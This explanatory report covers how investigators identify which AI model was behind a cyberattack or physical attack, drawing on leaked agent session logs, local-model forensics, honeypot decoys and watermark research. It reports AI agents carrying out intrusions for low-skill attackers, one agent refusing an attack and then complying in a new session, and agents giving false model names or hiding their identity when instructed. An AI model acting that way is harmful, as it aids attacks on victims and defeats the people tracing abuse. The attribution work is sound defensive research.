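OALABS, a malware research group, obtained more than 1,000 Claude Code and Codex sessions from one attacker who had broken into at least 14 companies. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes how he ran both agents on someone else's server, and how its owner noticed, downloaded his entire working directory and passed it to the researchers. His prompts were full of typing errors and typically as vague as "Recon this", and Claude worked out the rest. OALABS concluded that the agent had supplied much of the technical skill he seemed to lack. Investigators who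 had only the victims' records might have taken him for a competent hacker.

The logs also helped to identify him. He had asked Claude to improve his CV, which contained his full name, education and LinkedIn profile. OALABS at first suspected he had planted the CV to mislead investigators but later decided it was genuine, according to SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*. When he asked Claude to list the connections to one of his servers, the list included home broadband addresses in Addis Ababa. His copy of Claude Code was stolen from a Czech software developer, so if the stolen login still worked, Anthropic's account records would have pointed to that developer. SlashGear reports that the models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and that Claude flagged nine requests as policy violations and Codex flagged one.

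The sessions did not show that he had made any money. They also cannot show what he would have managed with a different model, and he already had two. Sela estimated that Cursor's agent made the Aur0ra hackers 30 to 50% faster, but this was his judgement from reading the logs, and he had no comparison group of hackers working without the agent.

Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* covers three more of Gambit's investigations. In one, a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, during intrusions into six organisations in late June 2026. Gambit had only medium confidence in linking the operator to The Gentlemen, a gang that rents out its ransomware, but named the model and version without that reservation. At one victim, Claude refused to continue because it had recognised a live system and saw no confirmed permission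 to attack it, but it complied in a new session. Records like this show which version of the safeguards failed, which would help to settle whether a developer has since fixed the problem. At an Australian energy utility, Claude uploaded an edited configuration to a firewall, which then became unreachable. The utility's staff would have seen the outage but might not have learned that a model's mistake had caused it.

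In October 2026 the security company SOCRadar found seven more exposed servers, this time linked to affiliates of The Gentlemen and of another gang, INC. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the servers also held stolen credentials and 46 builds of the gangs' encryption software.

Models can also help attackers at an earlier stage. An operation that Gambit calls Zerofot searched the internet for passwords and access keys that companies had left exposed, using a scanner its operator had built with Codex and Claude Code. Between 5 April and 23 May 2026 it collected 2,975 working credentials from 1,742 computers. Gambit could identify the agents that built the scanner because the instructions to Codex survived. The owners of those computers could have seen only visits from the scanner, which no longer needed a model to run. The credentials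 included keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini, the kind that attackers use to run models on someone else's account.

Sometimes the files show that an attacker had a model but leave its role unclear. The DFIR Report, a security intelligence service, examined an exposed server with more than 13,000 files from an operation called Bissa scanner, which had made over 900 successful break-ins. Its researchers found that Claude Code had helped the operator understand and repair his software, while his own scanner had carried out the attacks. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* reports that the researchers did not have the prompts, so they could not tell whether the operator had deceived Claude. The operator also ran his own relay for AI requests, which can make the model name in a log less reliable.

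In the cases collected by Cisco Talos, the evidence linking AI to an attack is often incomplete. Talos recovered the standing instructions written for a French-speaking credential thief's AI and the resulting tools, but no conversations. A Turkish-speaking operator had AI assistants throughout his servers and, at the peak, 582 hijacked computers mining cryptocurrency for him, but nothing in the recovered conversations tied the AI to the mining software. In a bulk email scheme, the logs showed that AI had written the messages for a planned campaign, but not that anyone had sent them.

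Talos concluded that safeguards had offered little protection "across the board", not just in one company's model. It also concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what AI could do for him. Novices got crude tools that they could not improve, while experts built sophisticated ones. If this is right, the OALABS attacker's 14 victims are a poor guide to what most beginners achieve, and how much a model contributes to an attack depends heavily on who is using it. Talos also saw one attacker abandon a model that kept refusing and finish the work with an uncensored one, which weakens any claim that the first developer's safeguards decided the outcome.

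### Malware that calls a model

Some malware queries a model for instructions while it runs, so its code has to contain the model's name or the address of a server that provides a model. Investigators who find such a program can identify the model without a session log.

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it believed was the first AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock sent fixed prompts to gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released earlier that month, and ran the scripts the model wrote. It reached the model through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. OpenAI would have had no record of these requests, but anyone who read the code could see which model the program was designed to use. ESET had found no victims. Researchers at New York University then said that they had written the program as an academic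 prototype and uploaded it to a public malware-scanning site during testing. Early reports had identified the model correctly but were wrong about who made the program and why.

A real attack had already provided a similar example. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, malware emailed to Ukrainian government bodies, and linked it with moderate confidence to the Russian military hacking group APT28. LameHug got its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, through a service run by Hugging Face. Hugging Face would therefore have held any record of the requests.

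The third of Gambit's investigations concerned RAGE, a program that breaks into servers to mine cryptocurrency. Its "AI Orchestrator" uses a DeepSeek model to advise the operator on managing the hijacked machines. Knowing the developer is less helpful for locating records in this case, because DeepSeek both runs its models as a hosted service and publishes files that anyone can download. An investigator would need the server address in the program's settings to know whether DeepSeek could have logged the requests.

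### What locally run models leave on disk

The software that runs a downloaded model may keep records. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, tested three widely used programs: Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp. He installed each on clean Windows and Linux machines and copied the disks before and after to see which files each program had added. He then typed ten preset prompts, shut the machines down normally and searched the disks.

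| Program | What identifies the model | What he recovered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | A list of digital fingerprints, one for each part of the model | All ten typed prompts | The model's answers, and prompts sent by other software |
| LM Studio | Folder names that give the publisher and model, and the model's name in each saved chat | All ten prompts and all the answers | Nothing from the test |
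| llama.cpp | The model file, and its location in the computer's command history | Prompts included in the command that started the program | Every prompt typed after the program had started |

The fingerprints in Ollama's list are SHA-256 hashes, which are 64-character strings calculated from files of any size. Changing a single letter in a file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same one. If the hash of a file on a suspect's computer matches that of a published model file, the suspect had that exact file, at the same level of compression. An investigator who recovers an open-weight model can also run it on the recovered prompts and compare the answers, whereas a hosted model leaves behind only a name that the investigator has to trust.

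Hash matching fails if someone has altered the model, because even slight retraining changes the hash. Investigators can then read a description stored inside the model file, which gives the model's general design, number of parameters and degree of compression. This may narrow the search to a family of models, but it is weaker evidence because whoever altered the file could have edited the description too.

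Finding the model file on an attacker's computer proves possession, but investigators still have to connect it to the attack. Ollama's history records prompts typed at the keyboard, so it is least helpful in the cases that matter most, where a harness sends the prompts. Ollama's server log can show when the model loaded and when requests arrived, but it may contain the prompts only if the user has turned on detailed logging. LM Studio keeps a separate record of requests from other software, so it would preserve more of an agent's work.

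Murtuza's recovery rates describe users who were not trying to hide anything. He assumed that the investigator had full legal access to the computer and that the suspect had not used disk encryption or other advanced precautions. A more careful user could keep the model on an encrypted drive or delete the saved chats. Murtuza expects sophisticated attackers to prefer llama.cpp because it leaves less evidence. Prompts typed into llama.cpp may survive only in the computer's memory, which is cleared when the machine shuts down.

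The developer of a hosted model can find misuse in its own records and sometimes trace the attacker from there. But when an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, investigators usually have to find the attacker and seize the machine before they can identify the model, unless the attacker has left a server exposed.

### Why the logs exist and who publishes them

Nearly all of this evidence exists because an attacker was careless. Aur0ra left its server open, and the OALABS attacker stored his files on a computer whose owner could copy them. In the Mexican case, the attacker told Claude to delete logs and command history, and Claude objected that such instructions were "red flags", yet the conversations ended up where strangers could read them. Researchers cannot use these finds to estimate how often attackers use Claude or Codex, or how skilled the typical user is, because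 the finds leave out attackers who keep their servers closed and wipe their files.

The logs are text files, so in principle an attacker, or a rival of the developer, could easily forge one that names any model. Nobody has shown that this happened in the cases described here, and some would have been hard to fake. Inventing 1,000 consistent sessions full of failures and typing errors would take a lot of work, although a model could do much of it. The best protection is to check the logs against something their writer did not control, such as the victims' systems or the developer's accounts. The developer confirmed the Mexican case. Reuters identified victims in the Aur0ra case, but that helps verify the attacks, not which model was used.

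Gambit used a similar approach with an attacker who had aimed three open-source harnesses at hundreds of online retailers. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) bases its findings on the stolen data and tools on the attacker's server, malicious code that Gambit confirmed on victims' websites, and logs containing the AI's claims. Between 10 and 15 September the attacker launched 105 attack projects, and Gambit counted at least 27 companies as compromised. A sceptic could reasonably have discounted that count if it had relied on the AI's claims alone.

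A court would ask more about how the files were handled. Murtuza's procedure includes hashing every disk image, to show later that nobody has changed it, and logging everyone who handles the evidence. The owner of the OALABS server downloaded a directory and gave it to acquaintances. That was enough for the researchers, but a developer's lawyers would want to know what else had been on the server and who could have edited the files.

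The public mostly learns about these discoveries from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Gambit is the main source for the Mexican, Aur0ra, Gentlemen, Zerofot, RAGE and retailer cases, and it published the Mexican case together with the news that it had raised $61 million from investors. Naming a famous model is better advertising than reporting that an attacker used some software. This is a reason to check Gambit's adjectives and percentages more carefully than its identification of the model, which Anthropic could have contradicted and, in the Mexican case, effectively confirmed. Dragos also sells security, but it warned in its report that some public discussion had exaggerated what AI can do to industrial systems.

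Security companies also decide whether to name the model. Cisco Talos had prompt logs from many attackers, and such logs normally identify the model, but its case studies mostly refer to "AI" or "the model", so readers learn that safeguards failed but not whose. Talos presumably wanted to describe a general problem rather than shame one supplier, and its customers need advice on defence more than a ranking of developers. But a session cannot damage a developer's reputation if nobody tells the public that its model was used.

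## Working out the model from traces left at the target

If an attacker leaves no server open and no files behind, the victim has only what reached its own systems. That may be the text of a scam email or ransom note, the code of a malicious program, the commands someone ran on a server, or a record of network traffic. Such traces rarely include a model's name. Burnham's phrase "speed and nature of the activity" describes evidence of this kind, from which the government concluded only that the activity was "AI-enabled".

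To identify a particular model, investigators have to compare the traces with the typical behavior of models they know. One group of researchers has proved that text alone cannot, in general, identify with certainty the model that wrote it. Others have built systems that name the right model nine times out of ten, which is compatible with the proof because a system can often guess correctly without being certain.

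### Why text alone cannot give certainty

Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) give the proof in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, which PLOS Complex Systems published in February 2026. They treat a model as the set of all the texts it can produce and ignore how often it produces each one. An investigator who finds a text can rule out every model whose set does not contain it. The question is whether enough texts will leave only one model.

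They answer it with identification in the limit, a framework Mark Gold introduced in 1967. The investigator receives texts from an unknown model one at a time, without end. The texts can come in any order, but every text the model can produce must eventually appear. After each one, the investigator names a model that could have produced everything so far. The investigator succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is the right model, even if nobody can tell when that point has come. A group of models is identifiable in the limit if a single method of guessing succeeds for every model in the group and every order of texts.

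A toy example shows how this can fail. In it, models can write only the letter x. Model 1 can write only "x", Model 2 can write "x" and "xx", and so on for every number, and an unlimited model can write strings of any length. If the investigator has seen "x", "xxx" and "xxxxx", Model 5 could have written them all, but so could every higher-numbered model and the unlimited one.

A cautious investigator always names the smallest model that fits the texts seen so far. This works if the source is a numbered model, because its longest string eventually turns up and the guess stops changing. If the source is the unlimited model, longer strings keep appearing, and the investigator moves from Model 5 to Model 8 to Model 20 and never settles on an answer. A bolder investigator switches to the unlimited model at some point, say after seeing a five-letter string. If the source was Model 5, that guess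 is wrong, and no later text will reveal the mistake, because the unlimited model can write everything Model 5 can. Any method that correctly identifies the unlimited model has to make this switch after some finite number of texts, so it fails for some numbered model.

Cebrian and colleagues argue that real models form a similar series because of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on extra material. A large open-weight model corresponds to the unlimited model. For any collection of texts an investigator might find, someone could in theory fine-tune a copy that produces exactly those texts and no others. The collection would then fit both the copy and the original, so the investigator could not tell from it which one the attacker used. Cebrian and colleagues assume such narrow copies for simplicity. Real copies can write almost everything their parents can, so they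 are no easier to tell apart for an investigator who looks only at what a model is able to write.

A short, known list of suspects would help. If the only models were Models 1 to 5, naming the smallest one that fits would always work eventually, and a similar method works for any finite list of models whose sets of possible texts differ. But large models differ mainly in what they tend to write, since almost any of them will write almost anything with the right prompt. Cebrian and colleagues therefore added a case with only two models, both able to write every string of x's. The first writes odd-length strings half the time, and the second does so five times out of six. Gold's rules allow the strings to arrive in order of length whichever model is the source, in which case the investigator sees the same sequence and can never tell the two models apart.

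Without that rule, the same two models are easy to separate. Suppose the strings are a random sample of what the responsible model writes. Every even-length string is then three times as likely to come from the first model as from the second, and every odd-length string is 0.6 times as likely. After ten strings of each kind, the evidence favours the first model by (3 × 0.6)¹⁰, or about 357 to 1. The second model could still have written the same 20 strings, but if the two models were equally suspect at the start, few people would ask for more evidence.

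Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random samples could reveal such differences. They also describe their setting as the most favourable one for defenders, since the investigator gets unlimited data. The amount of data does favour the investigator, but its order may not, because an opponent who controls the order can hide the frequencies, which are the investigator's best evidence. The proof therefore fits a real attack better the more the attacker selects which outputs to use. A propagandist who generates 100 posts and publishes the one that sounds least like a machine is close to Gold's opponent. An agent that sends thousands of unedited commands to a server gives the victim something much closer to a random sample.

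### How many models an investigator would have to consider

The second part of their argument is a count of suspects. Using a Stanford University database that listed 359 models and 112 data sets by January 2025, they asked how many variants people could make by fine-tuning. If someone can fine-tune each open-weight model on any one data set, the number of candidates is

closed models + open models × (1 + data sets)

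There were more than 30,000 candidate models by 2025, and the number had doubled about every six months since 2019. If people can combine two data sets, there are about a million candidates, and the number doubles every 4.3 months. With three, there are about ten million, and the number doubles every 3.4 months.

Most of the possible variants of a model have never been made. The attackers whose logs researchers have recovered used a handful of well-known models, though careful attackers may choose differently. Reputational deterrence also often doesn't require identifying the exact variant. If investigators could show that the attacker's model descends from Alibaba's Qwen, news reports would name Alibaba whichever copy the attacker had used. Whether Alibaba would deserve the blame for a copy that someone else had stripped of its safeguards is a separate question.

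Cebrian and colleagues also estimated the computing needed to test a text against every known model. For a text of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), the Frontier supercomputer would need about 1.3 seconds at best. Testing everything Americans generate with AI in a year would take it about 200 years. That rules out monitoring a whole country, but someone investigating a single attack could use far more than 1.3 seconds of computing time. A bigger obstacle for that investigator is that the test requires the model's files, which the developers of most hosted models keep secret.

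### Decoys that prompt an agent to name its model

The most detailed experiment on identifying an attacking agent appeared in November 2026. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) worked with honeypots, decoy systems that defenders set up to attract attackers. The title refers to a biblical story in which people were identified by how they pronounced one word.

A defender who runs a honeypot sees the requests and commands that arrive, but cannot see the agent's reasoning or query its model. The defender can, however, decide what the decoy requires of visitors. One decoy poses as a server that holds access keys for electricity substations. To collect the keys, an agent must go through steps that look like ordinary security procedure, and each step produces evidence.

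As a first step, the server opens a session only if the visitor states which model it is running on. It rejects blanks, placeholders and names from a list of common fakes. Its error message repeats what the field should contain but never gives an example, because agents would copy it.

Next, to obtain the keys, the agent must submit a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. Models phrase these texts differently. The software counts the sequences of two to five letters in each text, gives more weight to the distinctive ones, and compares the result with stored averages for known models. Adding a newly released model requires a few samples of its writing but no retraining.

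If the agent has declared a valid name, the software accepts it. Otherwise, the software picks the known model whose writing is closest to the agent's.

Pasquini and colleagues tested this with 15 models on three popular harnesses, Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode. They also ran one of the models, Claude Opus 5, on Anthropic's Claude Code. Each run gave the agent one of seven tasks, such as stealing credentials or getting in unnoticed. On the two decoys that collected both names and writing, the software identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs. It was about as accurate on harnesses or kinds of task that were new to it. Accuracy ranged from 100% for Grok 4.6 to 79% for Hy3.

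Most of this accuracy came from the declared names, which alone identified the model in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the decoy. Writing style alone identified it in only 36% to 54%. That is far better than the roughly 7% expected from guessing among 15 models, but it would be weak evidence against any one developer.

In about a third of the runs, the agent gave at least one false name. Of the 15 models, 13 falsely claimed at least once to be the retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 12 claimed to be OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the names of six older models before its own. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that these names are common in training data, or that developers trained some models on the output of older ones. Their most accurate method was to ignore known fakes and take the first valid name that remained, which was right in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking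 the first name given. A victim who took "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" in a server log at face value could easily blame Anthropic for an attack that ran on another company's model.

In a separate test, Pasquini and colleagues hid an instruction in the decoy that told the agent to report its model. None of the 30 agents named its own model, and all of them identified the hidden text as a manipulation attempt. When the decoy instead required a model name to log in, 14 of 15 agents gave the right one.

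### Identifying the harness

Another decoy identifies the harness using mechanical differences between harnesses, which affect what reaches the victim even when the model behaves identically.

Hermes Agent and OpenClaw shorten certain passwords and access tokens before the model reads them, each by its own rules, while OpenCode and Claude Code leave them whole. The decoy "leaks" three credentials in different formats, and every harness leaves at least one of them usable. If the agent later tries to log in with a shortened credential, the way it was shortened points to the harness. The decoy also delays one answer for 150 seconds and records how long the other side waits, because harnesses set different time limits for a command. It also checks whether several requests arrive together or one after another.

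These tests identified the right harness in 92% of runs, ranging from 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw to 96% for Claude Code. The rules for the tests came from the harnesses' source code, which was read beforehand, so nobody had tuned them to the results. The evidence allowed a firm conclusion in 44% of runs, and that conclusion was always correct. The other correct answers came from weaker signs that a model could imitate, such as by setting its own time limit. Claude Opus 5 was the only model to run on Claude Code, so the model and the harness cannot be separated in those runs.

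As with ARTEX in the attack on the European Commission, knowing the harness seldom settles which developer supplied the model.

### What happens when the attacker hides the model's identity

An attacker who knows about such decoys can tell the agent to lie. Pasquini and colleagues instructed six models never to reveal their identity and to give a false name instead. The agents used the false name in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%. Identification by writing style was much less affected, with accuracy of 81% in normal runs and 77% in runs with the instruction, which did not tell the agents to disguise their writing.

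Both style figures are well above the 54% that the same decoy achieved in the main experiment. The concealment test used only one task and six models, and the software had stored samples of every model, harness and task involved, so an attacker outside the laboratory would probably be harder to identify.

Pasquini and colleagues propose accepting the name a model gives for itself only if the software has writing samples for that model, and relying on style otherwise. This raised accuracy under concealment from 8% to 79%, but only because all three false names belonged to models outside the 15 the software had samples for. If an attacker told a Chinese open-weight model to call itself Claude Opus 5, the software would accept the name because it has samples for that model. Defenders could also check the name against the writing, but the experiment did not test this. This weakness matters for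 reputation because someone who wanted to embarrass a developer would use the name of its best-known model.

Another limitation is that the study includes few of the most capable proprietary models, because they refused the attack tasks. Pasquini and colleagues could include Claude Opus 5 only through Anthropic's programme for approved security work. The developers with the most to lose from being named are therefore the least well represented.

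Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attacking program that recognised open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed the signs to look for, and 19% of the time otherwise. They call deception "a depreciating asset" and respond with software that keeps designing new decoys. In a small trial on the open internet, a decoy attributed an attack to DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. Neither the model nor the harness had been in the experiment, so a decoy can name a model it has no samples of, although nobody can check whether the answer is right outside a laboratory.

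### What other methods need from the victim

A victim can use Shibboleth only if it installed a decoy before the attack and the attacker visited the decoy. The other methods need different kinds of access, some of which the victim of a break-in never has.

Trace, by Murali Ediga and Sudipta Chattopadhyay, comes closest to identifying a model from evidence left at the target. It uses the commands the model runs on a honeypot and does not depend on declared names. Pasquini and colleagues report that it named the right model family in 98% of sessions, in a test with seven models and a single scenario. Each model came from a different family, so the test cannot show whether Trace recognises families or just those seven models.

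Pasquini earlier helped develop *LLMmap* (2024), which sends an application chosen questions and uses the answers to identify the underlying model. It can tell 42 models apart with eight questions. This suits a customer who suspects that a reseller's "Claude" is a cheaper model, but the victim of a break-in cannot question the attacker's model. *LLMmap* may also work poorly on fine-tuned copies. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran it as a comparison for a new method, it ranked the correct parent model first for only 5 of 22 suspect models and in the top three for 11. A test run for a competing method may not show *LLMmap* at its best, but the result suggests that tracing a copy to its parent is harder than recognising an unmodified model.

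*AgentTrace* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. The investigator tells an agent to copy ambiguous strings into a command and identifies the model from how the agent repairs the resulting errors. Again, the investigator must be the one giving the agent instructions.

Scams are different, because the victim talks to the attacker's model. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, had one AI agent hold ordinary conversations with others on topics such as customer support. From a few turns, a classifier identified with 98% accuracy which of six models the agent was talking to. It distinguished two sizes of the same OpenAI open-weight model 95% of the time. But White and colleagues produced all the conversations themselves, and the model to be identified was always one of the six. They did not try to name the models behind real scams,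 because they could not have checked the answers.

White and colleagues also tested whether their method could tell if two conversations came from the same agent, which can be checked in the real world. They measured this with AUC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen matching pair as more alike than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.77 with one pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent. On real conversations with suspected scammers, it scored 0.81 after repeated messages were removed. Police could use this to link scams without knowing which model wrote any of them. That would help to find the scammers, but the public would learn nothing about a developer.

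| Method | What the investigator needs | Reported result | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shibboleth (Pasquini and colleagues) | A decoy in place before the attack, which the agent visits | 90–92% among 15 models; 92% among four harnesses | An attacker who claims to use another model in the set |
| Trace | A honeypot that records the agent's commands | 98% among seven model families | Several models from one family; other scenarios |
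| *LLMmap* | The ability to send questions and read full answers | Tells 42 models apart with eight questions | Fine-tuned copies |
| White and colleagues | A conversation with the agent | 98% among six models | Models behind real scams |

Network traffic and browsing behaviour can also provide clues. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compares web-browsing AI agents by their encrypted connections, the requests they send and their actions on the page. The open-source agents all used the same model, so that any differences between them came from the agents. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) comes closer to identifying the model. A website records what a browsing agent clicks and when, and a classifier matches the pattern to one of 14 models. The method assumes the site already knows that the visitor is an agent.

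*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) analysed 33,580 proposed software changes to tell five coding agents apart. As with Cursor in the Aur0ra case, recognising the agent does little to identify the model if the agent can run on several.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer puts into a model's output. In the best-known scheme for text, the developer uses a secret key to label some of the possible next tokens "green" at each step, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose them. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens.

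The method needs many tokens that the model could have chosen differently. Suppose half of all tokens are green. An ordinary text of 200 tokens would have about 100 green ones, and the probability of getting 140 or more by chance is less than one in ten million. A command typed into a server offers few such choices, because one wrong character can make it fail and the file names come from the victim's own system. If a command has 20 tokens and only four could have been different, all four would be green by chance one time in 16. Evidence could build up over thousands of commands, but agents repeat many of them, and a repeated command adds no new evidence. Longer programs allow more choice in comments and variable names, but an attacker can delete the comments and rename the variables.

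Another weakness of watermarks as evidence is that the developer has to add them and usually holds the key needed to detect them. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can generally choose software that leaves the watermark out. With a hosted model, the developer could often find the same information in its logs. But a watermark lasts longer than the logs. A phishing email that surfaced two months after an attack could still carry one, when logs kept for seven or 30 days would be gone.

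*TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the fingerprinting method of the same name, proposes a watermark for an agent's actions. The watermark helps developers prove that a reseller is passing off their agent as something else. It is in the agent's own log of its actions, which the victim of an attack does not have.

### What forensic linguists say

Courts already hear from linguists about who wrote a threatening letter or a disputed will, and they have begun to study which model wrote a text. Mikros (2025) reviewed this research in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* and found good evidence that models leave signatures that can be recognised, especially when there are few candidate models. One classifier could tell code written by GPT-4.1 from code by the closely related GPT-4o with more than 97% accuracy.

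Results are much less consistent when the conditions change. In one contest, a system that Mikros helped to build scored about 56 out of 100 for naming the model behind English texts, which was still better than the median entry. Another team scored about 95 in a contest with different texts and models. New model versions can erase a signature that linguists have learned to recognise, and fine-tuning complicates any claim about the source. Mikros recommends that experts say which versions their claims cover and keep testing their methods on new releases. He would treat a watermark as "supportive, not dispositive", meaning it can back up other evidence but should not decide a case.

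Investigators can also make an earlier mistake, about whether a machine wrote the text at all. Mikros cites a study in which one detector flagged nearly 98% of English essays by Chinese students as machine-written. Many phishing emails come from people writing in a second language, so such a detector could flag an attack that involved no AI. Attackers can also hide machine-written text from detectors by replacing letters with look-alikes from another alphabet, which in one experiment reduced seven detectors to the level of chance.

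Mikros points to the Daubert standard, under which US federal judges consider whether experts have tested a method, whether others have reviewed and accepted it, and how often it is wrong. He concludes that current detectors often fall short of this standard. Systems that name a model also have trouble with the error-rate requirement, because their published error rates come from tests in which every attacker used a model on the list.

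### How often a name would be right

In a closed-set test, the method is given every possible source in advance. In an open-set test, some samples come from sources outside that list, and the method should label them "unknown". *Known By Their Actions* describes the open-set test as more realistic, because a website's operators cannot know in advance every agent that will visit. New models are easy to add to Pasquini and colleagues' writing classifier, but it always returns the nearest model on its list rather than "unknown".

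Suppose a method is 90% accurate on the models it knows and always names one of them. Investigators use it on 100 attacks, 40 of which used a model it does not know. The 40 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real share. The method names the right model in 54 of the 60 attacks that used known models and the wrong one in six. It names the wrong model in all of the other 40. In total, 54 of the 100 names are right and 46 are wrong, although the method's makers measured 90% accuracy on known models.

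The result depends heavily on the assumed share of attacks that use unknown models. If 10 of the 100 attacks used them, 81 names would be right, and if 70 did, only 27 would be. Some of the wrong names might still lead to the right developer, because a fine-tuned copy may write much like its parent. Declared names also help, because an agent can name a model that the software has never seen.

A method that can answer "unknown" makes fewer false accusations but leaves more attacks unattributed. Suppose it correctly answers "unknown" for 30 of the 40 unknown cases, but also does so by mistake for ten of the 60 known ones, nine of which it would have named correctly. It then names a model in 60 attacks and is right in 45 of them, or 75%. The other 40 attacks are left unattributed.

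A figure of 54% appears just high enough for an English civil case, but the developer's lawyers could easily overturn it. If attackers used unknown models in 45 of the 100 attacks instead of 40, the method would be right 49.5% of the time, and neither side could prove which figure was correct. A judge would also want evidence about the attack in question, such as a recovered file or a matching session in the developer's logs. No criminal court could convict anyone on a figure like this. In a US federal court, the developer could argue under Daubert that the published 10% error rate is a poor guide to real-world attacks, where the true rate might be 46%.

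Newspapers have no such rule. A reporter could accurately write that a security company's software had identified a particular model, and readers would take this to mean that the attackers had used it. In the example, 46 of 100 such stories would name the wrong model, damaging the developer's reputation even if its safeguards were excellent. A careful editor would ask the developer for a response before publishing and include the method's limits in the story.

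Investigators can make better use of such a result because they can use it to choose which developer to ask first for a matching session. If the developer finds none, the guess may still be right, since the logs may have expired. If the attackers ran the named open-weight model themselves, no developer has logs to search, and investigators have only the 54% figure.

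## Biological and other physical attacks

Shibboleth and the other methods of identifying a model from a distance need the model to send something to the target, such as an email or a command. In a poisoning or a bombing, the model instead explains a step to a person, who carries it out by hand. Bacteria grow the same way whether the person growing them learned how from a chatbot, a textbook or a supervisor, so the advice leaves no trace in the result.

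Forensic scientists can identify the strain of a microbe and sometimes the stock it came from. Impurities in a chemical may reveal its supplier, and a surviving bomb component may carry a serial number that investigators can trace to a shop. If an attacker copied an unusual mistake from a model's answer, investigators could in principle question the likely models to see which of them repeat it. But a model may have learned the mistake from a textbook or web forum where the attacker could also have found it, so a match would be weak evidence that the attacker had used a model at all.

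### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to US news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. Scientists soon identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, which limited the search to laboratories that held it, but the FBI took years to narrow it further. It collected more than 1,000 samples of the strain and tested them for four mutations that scientists had found in the letters' spores. Eight samples contained all four, and the FBI traced all eight to a single flask at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland.

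In August 2008 the Justice Department named Bruce Ivins, the microbiologist in charge of the flask, as the sole attacker. He had killed himself a week earlier, so no jury heard the evidence. The department closed the case in February 2010, more than eight years after the first letters. It had earlier publicly called another scientist, Steven Hatfill, a "person of interest", and in 2008 it settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million.

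*Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* (2011), by a committee of the US National Academies, found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen independently when someone grew bacteria from another stock. The committee concluded that the Justice Department had overstated the link, and that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from.

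The FBI could compare the anthrax spores with those in a flask, but no such sample can show where someone got their knowledge. Ivins had worked with anthrax for decades and needed no instruction, but if a less experienced person had made the spores with a chatbot's help, the genetic tests would have come out the same. Much of the Justice Department's case against Ivins rested on ordinary records, including his emails and the hours he had spent alone in the laboratory at night, and chatbot session logs would be the same kind of evidence.

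### Phones, accounts and the attackers' own words

After a physical attack, the model usually becomes known because police have found the user. They may seize a phone or computer with conversations on it, or use a warrant to get account records from the developer. Sometimes the attacker tells people which model they used.

Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025, just before the vehicle exploded. Six days later, police said that he had used ChatGPT and other AI tools to plan the attack. According to Fortune (2025), police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. They were still examining his laptop, phone and watch.

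The first three premises of the reputational argument therefore held within a week. Police noticed the use of AI, identified the product and told the public, with details that reporters could print. They did not say which of ChatGPT's several models had answered Livelsberger, but the brand name was enough for readers to identify the company. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT helped plan Tesla cybertruck attack, police say*, Sheriff Kevin McMahill called the use of AI in planning an attack a "game changer" and alerted other police forces. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger only information that was already public.

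Police can also ask the developer for chat records. *Police seeks AI chat logs to aid triple murder probe* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in July 2026, detectives investigating a triple murder in KR Puram, a district of Bengaluru, India, asked Google for detailed records of one of the main suspects' alleged conversations with its Gemini chatbot. Developers generally keep consumer chatbot conversations in the user's account for longer than they keep API requests, which they delete after days or weeks, so police may still be able to get the conversations a month after an arrest. A copy from the developer is also harder to dispute than one from a suspect's laptop.

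In 2025, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, sent a manifesto to a Finnish newspaper before stabbing fellow pupils at his school. He allegedly wrote it with ChatGPT's help, according to the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, an academic research network (GNET, 2025). He also reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. An attacker's own claim about using a model is weak evidence by itself, because someone who wants attention may exaggerate, but police who have the attacker's phone can check it.

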